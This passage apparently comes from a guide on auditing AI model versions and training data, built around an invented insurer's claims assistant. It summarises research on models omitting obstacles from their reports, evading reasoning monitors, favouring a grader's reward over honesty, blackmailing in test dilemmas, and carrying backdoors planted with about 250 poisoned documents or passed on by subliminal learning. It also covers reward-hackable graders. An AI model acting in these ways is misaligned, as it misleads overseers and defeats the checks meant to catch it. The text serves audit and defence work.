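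The same study found that how often an AI examiner agrees with human graders depends on both the model and its instructions. With one set of instructions, exact agreement on one collection of queries fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini. With another set of instructions, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. If an auditor tests V1 and V5 with different examiners, the difference in scores may come from the examiner, so both versions need the same examiner with the same instructions.

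### GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results

OpenAI replaced its main model twice in just over four months in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from 9 July, GPT-6 Astra followed, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A customer who always used the newest main model would have used three in less than half an audit year.

The last of these changes brought clear gains in ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It scored 9 points higher on a test of scientific work and 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's own test of long office projects.

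The safety results did not improve in the same way. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as performing similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had been significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, but OpenAI saw that resistance decline when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

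Some of these changes would matter more than others to the insurer. For example, the assistant might be unable to open a customer's photographs and recommend denying the claim without mentioning the problem. Staff reviewing the recommendation would have no reason to look for that omission, and better scores on office work would not make up for it. An auditor who relied on tests of GPT-6 Astra would underestimate this risk, while one who tested only GPT-6.2 Astra might blame earlier decisions on a fault that was less common when the insurer made them.

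Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground even if alignment scores stay the same, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve. The system card's evidence that the newer model more often detects when it is being tested gives some support to his expectation about misleading tests. That evidence is also a reason to give less weight to small differences between the two versions' scores, in either direction.

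### When testing only the latest release is enough

Testing only the latest release is enough when the claim covers only that release's future decisions. For example, the insurer might be deciding whether to keep V5 next year, and the claim would be that V5, with its present instructions and filters, will wrongly recommend denial in no more than 1% of future cases. The failures of V1 to V4 are irrelevant to that claim, so the auditor can spend the whole budget on V5.

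The audit's claim has to be true as worded. If an older version still answers some requests, customers' experience will differ from the test result for V5, the latest release.

The test cases also need to resemble future ones. If the insurer handles about the same number of cases each month, V5's 100,000 decisions all come from December. A random sample of them may include many burst pipes but hardly any summer storms or holiday burglaries. The auditor can take cases that earlier versions decided during the rest of the year, run them through V5 and judge its recommendations. Those recommendations are evidence about V5, although the original decisions relate to a different audit claim.

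## Choosing model versions across the stages of development and use

The insurer's auditor can test all five versions of the claims assistant, because 59 cases from each come to only 295. An AI developer may hold dozens of versions, and an auditor rarely has time to test each one fully. Suppose a developer's reconciled inventory lists 30 versions and a full test takes 299 tasks. Testing every version would take 8,970 tasks. The auditor can manage with a little over half of that by choosing versions in three steps:

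1. Test every version that stands out as important or risky.
2. Draw some of the remaining versions at random and test those fully as well.
3. Run a short comparison on every version still left out.

### Versions the auditor has to test

| Version | Reason to test it | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Most used | Its errors reach the most people | Deployment logs and bills |
| Most capable | It sets the limit on what anyone could do with the company's models | Earlier test results for each capability |
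| Weakest safeguards | Nothing blocks a harmful request | The list of configurations |
| Largest change | Old test results are a poor guide to it | Training records and change logs |
| Linked to an incident | It may already have failed in use | Incident reports and complaints |

The list draws on two sets of European rules. The first is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted. Under its glossary, providers are to assess at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. The second is guidance on medical devices, which gives priority to novel products and allows any product with reported safety problems to be reviewed again.

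One version may meet several of these criteria, and the most capable version may differ from one capability to the next. Suppose six of the developer's 30 versions meet at least one criterion.

### Adding a random draw

If the auditor chose only those six, the audit would depend entirely on the auditor's idea of what is risky. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be a subtle change, so an auditor looking for large changes would probably have skipped it until the problem became public.

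The auditor therefore draws, say, eight of the other 24 versions at random. If all eight pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than six of the 24 are faulty, because with seven faulty versions, all eight would pass only 3.3% of the time. If only one version is faulty, the draw has just a one in three chance of including it, which is why the auditor picks the risky versions first.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a similar mix for a different kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that staff at the leading developers no longer understand what they approve, now that AI writes most of the code. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible, who have to explain it without AI doing the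 analysis for them. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on that work.

The auditor has a fixed budget and wide discretion. Some audits cover work that is important or novel, or that shows signs of little human review. Bodkin and colleagues want the auditor to choose a portion of the audits at random, or by stratified sampling across the company's units, so that the results can show a trend. After reading the files, the auditor may drop a piece of work chosen for its risk, but must explain why in a written report. The auditor must carry out every audit chosen to meet a random quota, because dropping the items that looked harmless would mean the rest were no longer a random sample.

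They also calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers come from the zero-failure formula, with the chance of detection in place of the confidence level. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits per quarter are almost certain to find at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to about 58%, and Bodkin and colleagues would then rely more on signs of risk. The scheme suits their purpose, which is to detect a widespread loss of understanding. Targeted choices matter more for finding a single dangerous model version.

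The table assumes random selection and independent failures. Model versions often inherit faults from each other, but this does not undermine a random draw from a fixed list, as with logged decisions. The draw is slightly more likely to find a faulty version when the list is short. If six of 24 versions are faulty, a random draw of nine includes at least one of them 96% of the time, compared with 92% for a very large population with the same share of faults.

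The auditor should report the two groups separately. The six targeted versions each have their own result, and only the random draw supports a conclusion about the other 24.

### What an auditor can learn at each stage

The stage of development a model version comes from affects what a test of it can show. In pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and solve problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

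| Stage | What the auditor can learn there | Capabilities that most need it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | What the model can do before training teaches it to refuse | Dangerous knowledge, recall of private text |
| Post-training | Which part of training changed a behaviour | Honesty, refusal, following instructions |
| Release candidate | What the company knew when it approved the release | Whatever the company cited in its decision |
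| Internal use | How the model acts with staff permissions and company tools | AI research, long tasks without supervision |
| Public use | What users really ask for and which errors reach them | The tasks customers use it for |
| Update | Which results changed for the same input | Anything customers already rely on |
| Retirement | Whether the version is really out of use and which of its decisions still stand | Decisions that people can still challenge |

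Few claims require evidence from all seven stages. The insurer's auditor needs records of use, updates and retirement to test the claim about this year's denials. Pretraining checkpoints would add little, and an insurer that rents its model couldn't supply them. An auditor testing a claim that no model can help build a weapon needs evidence from the earlier stages, because later safety training may hide an ability without removing it.

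*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) lists weights saved at set points in training among the evidence an auditor should have. Gomez, Buick and colleagues warn that tests of a model go out of date faster than reviews of a company's security or management. Before release, models may also change too quickly for full audits. Saved copies help because they stay the same while development continues. The auditor should agree the saving points before training starts, so the developer can't choose later which copies to keep.

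Internal use is easy to overlook. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have used their newest models internally before release, and that recent incidents involved models not yet available to the public. Rules that take effect at public release don't cover such incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly fills this gap with lighter tests at trigger points, such as a stage of development, an amount of training compute or an expansion of access. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. The provider must complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and again later if, for example, a major change or a serious incident undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. Before release, a model may therefore have broad permissions inside the company after passing only a light test. Brundage and colleagues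 propose that auditors also cover internal use and carry out extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

Auditors usually can't run a version after the company retires it. Under the Code, a provider's duty to monitor a model ends when it withdraws the model from the market, but customers may still be affected by the model's results. The auditor should ask the company to keep the weights, instructions and filters of every version used in the audit period until the audit is finished.

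### How o3 changed during one training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how saved checkpoints can help an auditor. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

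They wanted to know whether the model did what its developer wanted or what it had learned that graders reward. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, both lead to the same behaviour and no ordinary test can separate them. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty.
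2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred, but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. With about 300 runs for each copy, these were the shares that broke the promise:

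| Checkpoint | Grader described as rewarding task completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. An ordinary test would have recorded the broken promises without showing how strongly they depended on the grader. A test that signalled that honesty earns a high score could have misled an auditor into concluding that training had made the model more honest, because under that condition the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one.

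Running the full experiment on only the final model would have revealed the dependence on the grader, but not that it grew during this run. To fix the problem, a developer needs to know which stage it began in, because the cause could lie in pretraining, reinforcement learning or a later step.

One task and two checkpoints are weak evidence of a trend, but Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints just learned the documents better. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known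 party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

The increase was stronger on some evaluations than others, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the two sets of documents biased the comparison. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because both drew attention to honesty. An outside auditor would need permission to train copies of the model, which few have.

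If a developer saved checkpoints at regular intervals, the auditor can narrow down when a behaviour appeared without testing them all. Suppose there are 65 checkpoints, and the behaviour is absent from the first and present in the last. The auditor tests the middle one, keeps the half in which the change must have happened, and repeats. Six tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. This works only if the behaviour appears once and stays, so testing a few randomly chosen checkpoints as well is a useful check on that assumption.

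### The "similarly safe" rule in the EU code

An auditor could skip many tests if there were a reliable rule for treating two model versions as alike. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has one for systemic risks, its term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so it would not cover the insurer.

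The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". This is a model that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

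1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

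A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe, it may be able to extend the result to Sonnet by applying similar safeguards.

The rule has three strengths. It applies to each risk separately, so a model can count as similar to another for biology but not for hacking. It compares individual versions rather than whole product lines. It also accounts for safeguards, so Claude Fable and Claude Mythos would not count as the same just because they share weights.

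It fits a smaller model from the same family better than an update. The second condition treats lower scores as safer, which makes sense if the worry is that someone will use the model to attack others. Most updates are meant to raise scores, so they will often fail this condition and need the full assessment, as they should. But for the insurer, a lower score would mean more misread documents, so its auditor would have to reverse the condition before using it.

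The third condition depends on what the provider knows. None of OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update tracked sycophancy, so a company in that position could believe it met all three conditions, although a strict reader might count the expert testers' doubts about the update as reasonable grounds for concern. Sycophancy is not one of the four risks the Code requires every provider to assess, though harmful manipulation is. An auditor who borrows the rule should replace "no known differences" with "no differences found in tests designed to find them".

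Small differences can also add up. A similarly safe model could apparently become a reference once its own assessment is complete. If each of ten updates scores one point higher than the last and the provider dismisses each rise as minor, the tenth is ten points above the model that had the full external evaluation. The auditor can avoid this by comparing every new version with the last one to pass a full test rather than with its immediate predecessor.

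If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, a version could be released and retired within that period.

### Device groups in EU medical-device guidance

Such rules have existed longer for medical devices. Before certain medium-risk devices go on sale in the EU, a certifier called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system and a sample of its technical files. MDCG's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb and IVDR* (2019), which representatives of the member states endorsed, sets out how to choose the sample.

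The notified body samples the riskier of these devices by "generic device group", a set of devices with the same or similar intended purposes or a common technology. In practice, devices are in the same group if they share a code at a set level of the official European catalogue. The notified body reviews at least one representative device from each group before it issues a certificate. While the certificate is valid, for up to five years, the body reviews at least one file a year and 15% of the devices in each group. It usually reviews novel devices first. It doesn't review any device a second time until it has reviewed all the others, unless safety reports or other information require it.

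A change in December 2024 lets notified bodies reduce the share to as low as 5% until a full revision of the guidance appears (Van Garsse, *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*).

Some of the sampling rules for medical devices suit AI well. Two of them, giving priority to novelty and going back after an incident, are in the list of versions to test first. Notified bodies also have to record why they chose each sample. For most medium-risk implants, they review every device instead of sampling. An AI auditor can likewise review everything where a single missed failure would be too serious.

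The grouping itself suits AI updates poorly. All five versions of the insurer's assistant have the same purpose and use the same kind of technology, so they would fall into one group, and one version could represent all five. But in the invented figures for wrongful denials, V3 failed about twice as often as V2 and five times as often as V5. MDCG also lets one device include several variants or sizes, as long as the reviewer checks how the manufacturer has dealt with the differences. Engineers can usually work out what a longer needle changes, but they have to run an AI model to find out what new weights change.

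The percentages don't give much statistical assurance either. At 15%, a notified body would sample three from a group of 20. If it chose them at random and found nothing wrong, up to 11 of the 20 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. This matters less for devices because the sample is only one check on the manufacturer's whole quality system, and a device's design normally stays fixed between notified changes. A five-year cycle is far too slow for AI systems that change every few months.

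The European Commission has proposed replacing most of the later sampling with "for-cause" reviews, which a notified body would carry out only if it had cause for concern. TÜV Association's *Sampling* argues that this would end systematic assessment and put patients at risk. The association's members sell these assessments, so they have a financial interest in keeping them. *Sampling* concedes that the current rules burden manufacturers with few products too heavily, and suggests broader groups with a review rate that rises or falls with past results.

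One of the association's points still applies to AI. A for-cause review starts only after someone has noticed a problem, so it would have come too late for the GPT-4o update. A varying review rate would suit AI less well, because good results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Under either rule, the auditor can't establish from descriptions alone that two versions behave alike, so the auditor has to run them. The most efficient way is to give both versions the same inputs and compare each pair of results.

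Suppose the insurer's auditor draws 400 past cases, has V2 and V4 extract the facts from each, and checks both against the documents:

| | V4 correct | V4 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V2 correct** | 368 | 12 | 380 |
| **V2 wrong** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 371 | 29 | 400 |

V4 does worse than V2 on 12 cases and better on three, a net loss of nine cases out of 400. Its accuracy is 92.75%, which is 2.25 percentage points below V2's 95%. In the invented figures for the year, V4 made slightly fewer wrongful denials than V2, so the newer version can be better at one capability and worse at another.

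McNemar's test shows whether the loss could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 385 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because these don't favour either one. If the versions were equally accurate overall, each of the other 15 cases would be as likely to favour V2 as V4, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of three or fewer favouring V4 is the number of ways to choose zero, one, two or three cases out of 15, divided by all 2¹⁵ possible outcomes. Doubling it allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

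p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

A difference this uneven would therefore occur about 3.5% of the time if neither version were better. If the auditor had tested each version on its own random sample of 400 and found the same accuracies, the p-value would have been about 0.18. Pairing helps because a hard case is hard for both versions, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

The test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses. If V4 had done worse on 12 cases and better on 12 others, both versions would have had the same accuracy and the p-value would have been 1. Yet the 12 losses would still be 3% of the cases tested. Over V4's 340,000 decisions, that is about 10,000 customers whose documents V2 would have read correctly. If all 12 losses were handwritten forms, the average would not show a serious failure for one group of people. The auditor should therefore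 report the gains and losses separately and read every case that changed.

Some changes will come only from random variation between runs. This variation adds changed cases but doesn't favour either version in McNemar's test, because two runs of one version are equally likely to differ in either direction. Running V2 twice on the same 400 cases shows how many changes to expect from variation alone.

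For the developer with 30 versions, the auditor has now fully tested six targeted and eight random versions. The auditor then compares each of the other 16 with the most similar tested version, using 50 of the tasks that version was already given. If two versions would give different results on 10% of tasks, this comparison will find at least one difference 99.5% of the time. If all 50 results match, the upper bound on the share of tasks where the versions would differ is 5.8%. The comparison can therefore find a version that has changed a great deal, but it is too weak to justify treating two versions as interchangeable. The whole plan takes 14 × 299 + 16 × 50 = 4,986 tasks.

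McNemar's test is of little use for these short comparisons, because it can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six changed results, even if they all change in the same direction. With 16 comparisons, one or two may look bad by chance. The auditor should treat a poor result as a reason to give that version a full test on new tasks.

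## Choosing training data to inspect

Suppose the insurer's auditor tests V4 and finds that it misreads handwritten forms that V2 read correctly. The cause may be in the data the insurer used to train V4, such as a batch of carelessly transcribed forms. In other audits, the claim being tested is about the data itself, for example that the insurer did not train the assistant on any customer's medical records.

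Auditors need to test the model as well as inspect its training data. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of a system that helps employers decide whom to hire. The same dataset can produce a system that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. The data can show how careful the developer was and suggest what to test for, but the auditor has to run the system to find out whether it discriminates.

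### Small batches with large effects

A small dataset from a later training stage can shape a model's behaviour more than the much larger body of pretraining text. An auditor who divides reading time among sources in proportion to their number of documents would spend nearly all of it on pretraining text.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wanted to reduce misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4, such as blackmail, in fictional test dilemmas. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. Three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical problem worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

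By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 260 billion tokens of pretraining text. An auditor who split a thousand hours of reading between that text and the three million tokens of advice, in proportion to their size, would spend about 40 seconds on the advice.

The size of a dataset also doesn't measure its quality. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misconduct after training was 19% instead of about 1%.

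### Ranking the batches

The auditor can choose what to read in five steps:

1. List every data batch with its source, training stage, purpose and size.
2. Link each batch to the versions trained on it and the capabilities it could affect.
3. Rank the batches by influence, provenance and past problems.
4. Read a random sample from each high-ranking batch and from a few of the others.
5. Search the whole corpus by computer for specific things that a sample would probably miss.

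The best evidence of a batch's influence comes from comparing checkpoints saved before and after the developer trained on it. Without checkpoints, the auditor has to rely on signs such as whether the developer used the batch late in training or repeatedly, and whether it closely matches the capability under audit. Provenance covers who produced the data, whether outsiders could have altered it, and which AI model generated it, if any. Past problems include complaints, failed tests and errors found in earlier audits.

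Suppose the insurer rents a model and adapts it with its own data. For a claim about V5's recommendations, the auditor might rank the batches like this:

| Rank | Batch | Stage | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 corrected recommendations | Last fine-tuning before V5 | Late, directly about denials, and written in a hurry after complaints |
| 2 | 500 tasks with an automatic grader | Reinforcement learning | Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards |
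| 3 | 600,000 past cases with staff decisions | Earlier fine-tuning | Relevant, but earlier checks found few errors |
| 4 | 40,000 letters written by another AI model | Earlier fine-tuning | Mainly affects letters |
| 5 | Web pages and books | Pretraining | Broad influence, but only the provider can see them |

A random sample of 1,000 items from the insurer's own four batches combined would include about five of the corrected recommendations. The auditor should instead draw a random sample of 299 from the batch of corrected recommendations. If all 299 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of that batch is wrong. For a claim about letters, the fourth batch would have the highest priority.

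### What a small random sample can show

Reading a random sample works well for finding common faults, even in an enormous collection. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked five public collections of web text that developers use to train translation systems and language models. For each language they examined in a collection, the volunteers marked each of 100 random lines as usable, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all.

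An audit of 205 sets of text found that 87 were less than half usable and 15 had no usable lines. If none of 100 random lines is usable, the upper bound on the usable share is 3%, so that sample is enough to reject the set. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, but a difficult set in an unfamiliar language could take two hours.

The faults had gone unnoticed partly because the largest languages were fine. In mC4, one of the five collections, a line drawn at random has a more than 63% chance of coming from one of eight languages, all of near-perfect quality. The researchers found that about 93% of mC4 was correct when they weighted each language by its size, but only 72% when they counted every language equally. A developer serving speakers of a small language needs the result for that language, so each language should be a stratum.

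These figures are rough because the volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages and only one person judged each line. In one collection, volunteers who didn't know a language agreed with proficient speakers only 79% of the time on whether a line was usable.

A more recent audit used strata to decide which web pages to collect. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the researchers read 50 random documents from each of four groups of web pages in 22 languages. The pages were grouped by source and period, with two of each. On average, about 10% of the documents looked unnatural, but the share reached 30% in some languages. Newer pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were about half as likely to look unnatural as pages from the other groups.

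A sample of 50 documents is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If 5 of the 50 are unnatural, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The comparison between groups is more reliable because it draws on many languages.

### When 250 documents are enough to do harm

Reading training documents at random is unlikely to find a problem caused by only a handful of them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by adding altered documents to the training data. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor.

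The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

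Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally add. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors. The experiments show how few documents an attacker may need, but they do not show that the attack would last in a released product.

For the auditor, the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose 250 poisoned documents lie among N = 100 million. If the auditor reads n documents at random, each poisoned one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all 250 escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, that has to equal 0.05:

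n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 1.2 million

At one minute per document, the reading would take about ten years of full-time work. If the developer doubles the corpus, the reading time doubles too, but the attacker still needs only about 250 documents.

Good records of where the data came from can reduce the number of pages an auditor has to read. If the auditor suspects one batch of 50,000 pages from a site that anyone can edit, and all 250 documents are in it, reading about 600 of its pages gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one. If the suspicion is wrong, the auditor will find none of the documents and still won't know whether they are in the other batches.

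A computer can search all 100 million documents for exact copies of a passage, near-copies, policy numbers, pages from a named website, or rare phrases that recur in unrelated sources. The auditor still has to know what to look for. A search for odd-looking text would return far too many results, because at the 10% rate in the HPLT audit, about ten million documents would look unnatural. The auditor can read a random sample of the results to see how many matter, then refine the search. It also helps to plant a few known examples in a copy of the corpus and check that the search finds them.

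### Data that look harmless

Some training data can pass on a trait without containing anything a reader would recognise. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

1. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal or person.
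2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. They removed anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student about its favourites, without the teacher's instruction.

The students often picked up the preference. In the most striking case, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so an auditor reading the lists would be unlikely to tell them apart.

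The effect is far from universal. Students based on another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none of it, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights and needs fewer computing resources. Even then, it usually faded when the model was given different instructions from those used in training.

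Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while updating all the weights of a very small model (160 million parameters). They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights and training data. Among the students that showed a clear effect, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and by 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

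Nobody has yet shown how much this matters in large commercial models. The strongest results involve a teacher and student based on the same model, so the auditor should find out which model generated each batch and whether the student is based on it. The auditor should then test the teacher for harmful traits. The insurer's auditor, for example, could check whether the model that wrote the 40,000 letters tends to discourage appeals. If it does, the insurer can train a copy of the assistant without those letters and compare the two.

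The record should also cover how the teacher was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents expressed the preference. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that tricks a teacher learned for exploiting flawed tasks could also spread to other models through training examples the teacher produced.

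*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents an automated method for detecting a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method may eventually help, but the researchers tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA. It also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it might miss a trait that appears only after a trigger.

### Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders

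In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and graders instead of finished examples, so the tasks and graders are the data to inspect. They are now a major part of training. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in one year on such tasks and their software environments.

The auditor should check four things:

- whether the task description states everything the grader requires
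- whether the grader accepts wrong answers
- what information the grader receives
- what the model did in attempts that earned a high reward

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked nearly all of SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks. Each task describes a software fault, and the model earns a reward only if its repair passes hidden tests. Two AI models flagged suspicious tests and wrote alternative repairs that followed the description. The researchers counted a test as faulty only if one of these repairs failed it when run.

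Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs, often because it required something missing from the task description. At least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong. People checked only a sample of these verdicts. Two of the researchers, who did not know the verdicts, agreed with 33 of 45 flagged faults, so the 55% may be somewhat too high.

An auditor with limited time should start with the tasks that the model sometimes solves. The study's training method compares eight attempts at the same task and strengthens whatever the better-scoring attempts did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. In a typical set of SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the model had never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But the faulty tasks it had never solved had almost no influence on training, while the faulty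 tasks it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned.

Correcting the data raised scores modestly. A model trained on 512 checked tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Simply dropping the tasks the model never solved did not produce this gain, so auditors can't rely on a developer's pass rates instead of inspecting the graders.

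The number of faults an auditor finds also depends on the strength of the search. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models search for wrong repairs that would pass the tests of 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same instructions, found one for 57.8%. An audit report should therefore name the model used for the search, because a low rate may only mean that the search was weak.

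Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts that a developer had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the repair behaved differently from the correct one on a case the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong. Another AI reviewer would have put the figure higher, and no person checked either reviewer's judgments. One wrong repair detected the test's supposedly random inputs and looked up the answers in a table. Rajan recommends running the code wherever that can settle the question, because AI judges make too many mistakes. Even the extra tests that an AI model wrote to block wrong repairs failed on the correct repair 61.9% of the time.

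A grader can also receive information it shouldn't. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If the grader receives this text, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes monitors that rely on the reasoning less useful. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Graders also received the reasoning in some of OpenAI's training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

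Random inspection can easily catch this fault. If the grader was given the reasoning in 8% of attempts, an auditor who checked the grader's exact input for 36 randomly chosen attempts would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that included the reasoning. Reading only the grader's instructions might not have revealed the fault, because the error was technical.

The insurer's grader rewards V5 for matching staff's decision, so if staff wrongly denied a case, it rewards V5 for denying it too. The auditor can draw 59 of the 500 tasks, work out the right decision for each from the documents and policy, and then give the grader one right and one wrong answer per task.

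### Overlap between training data and audit items

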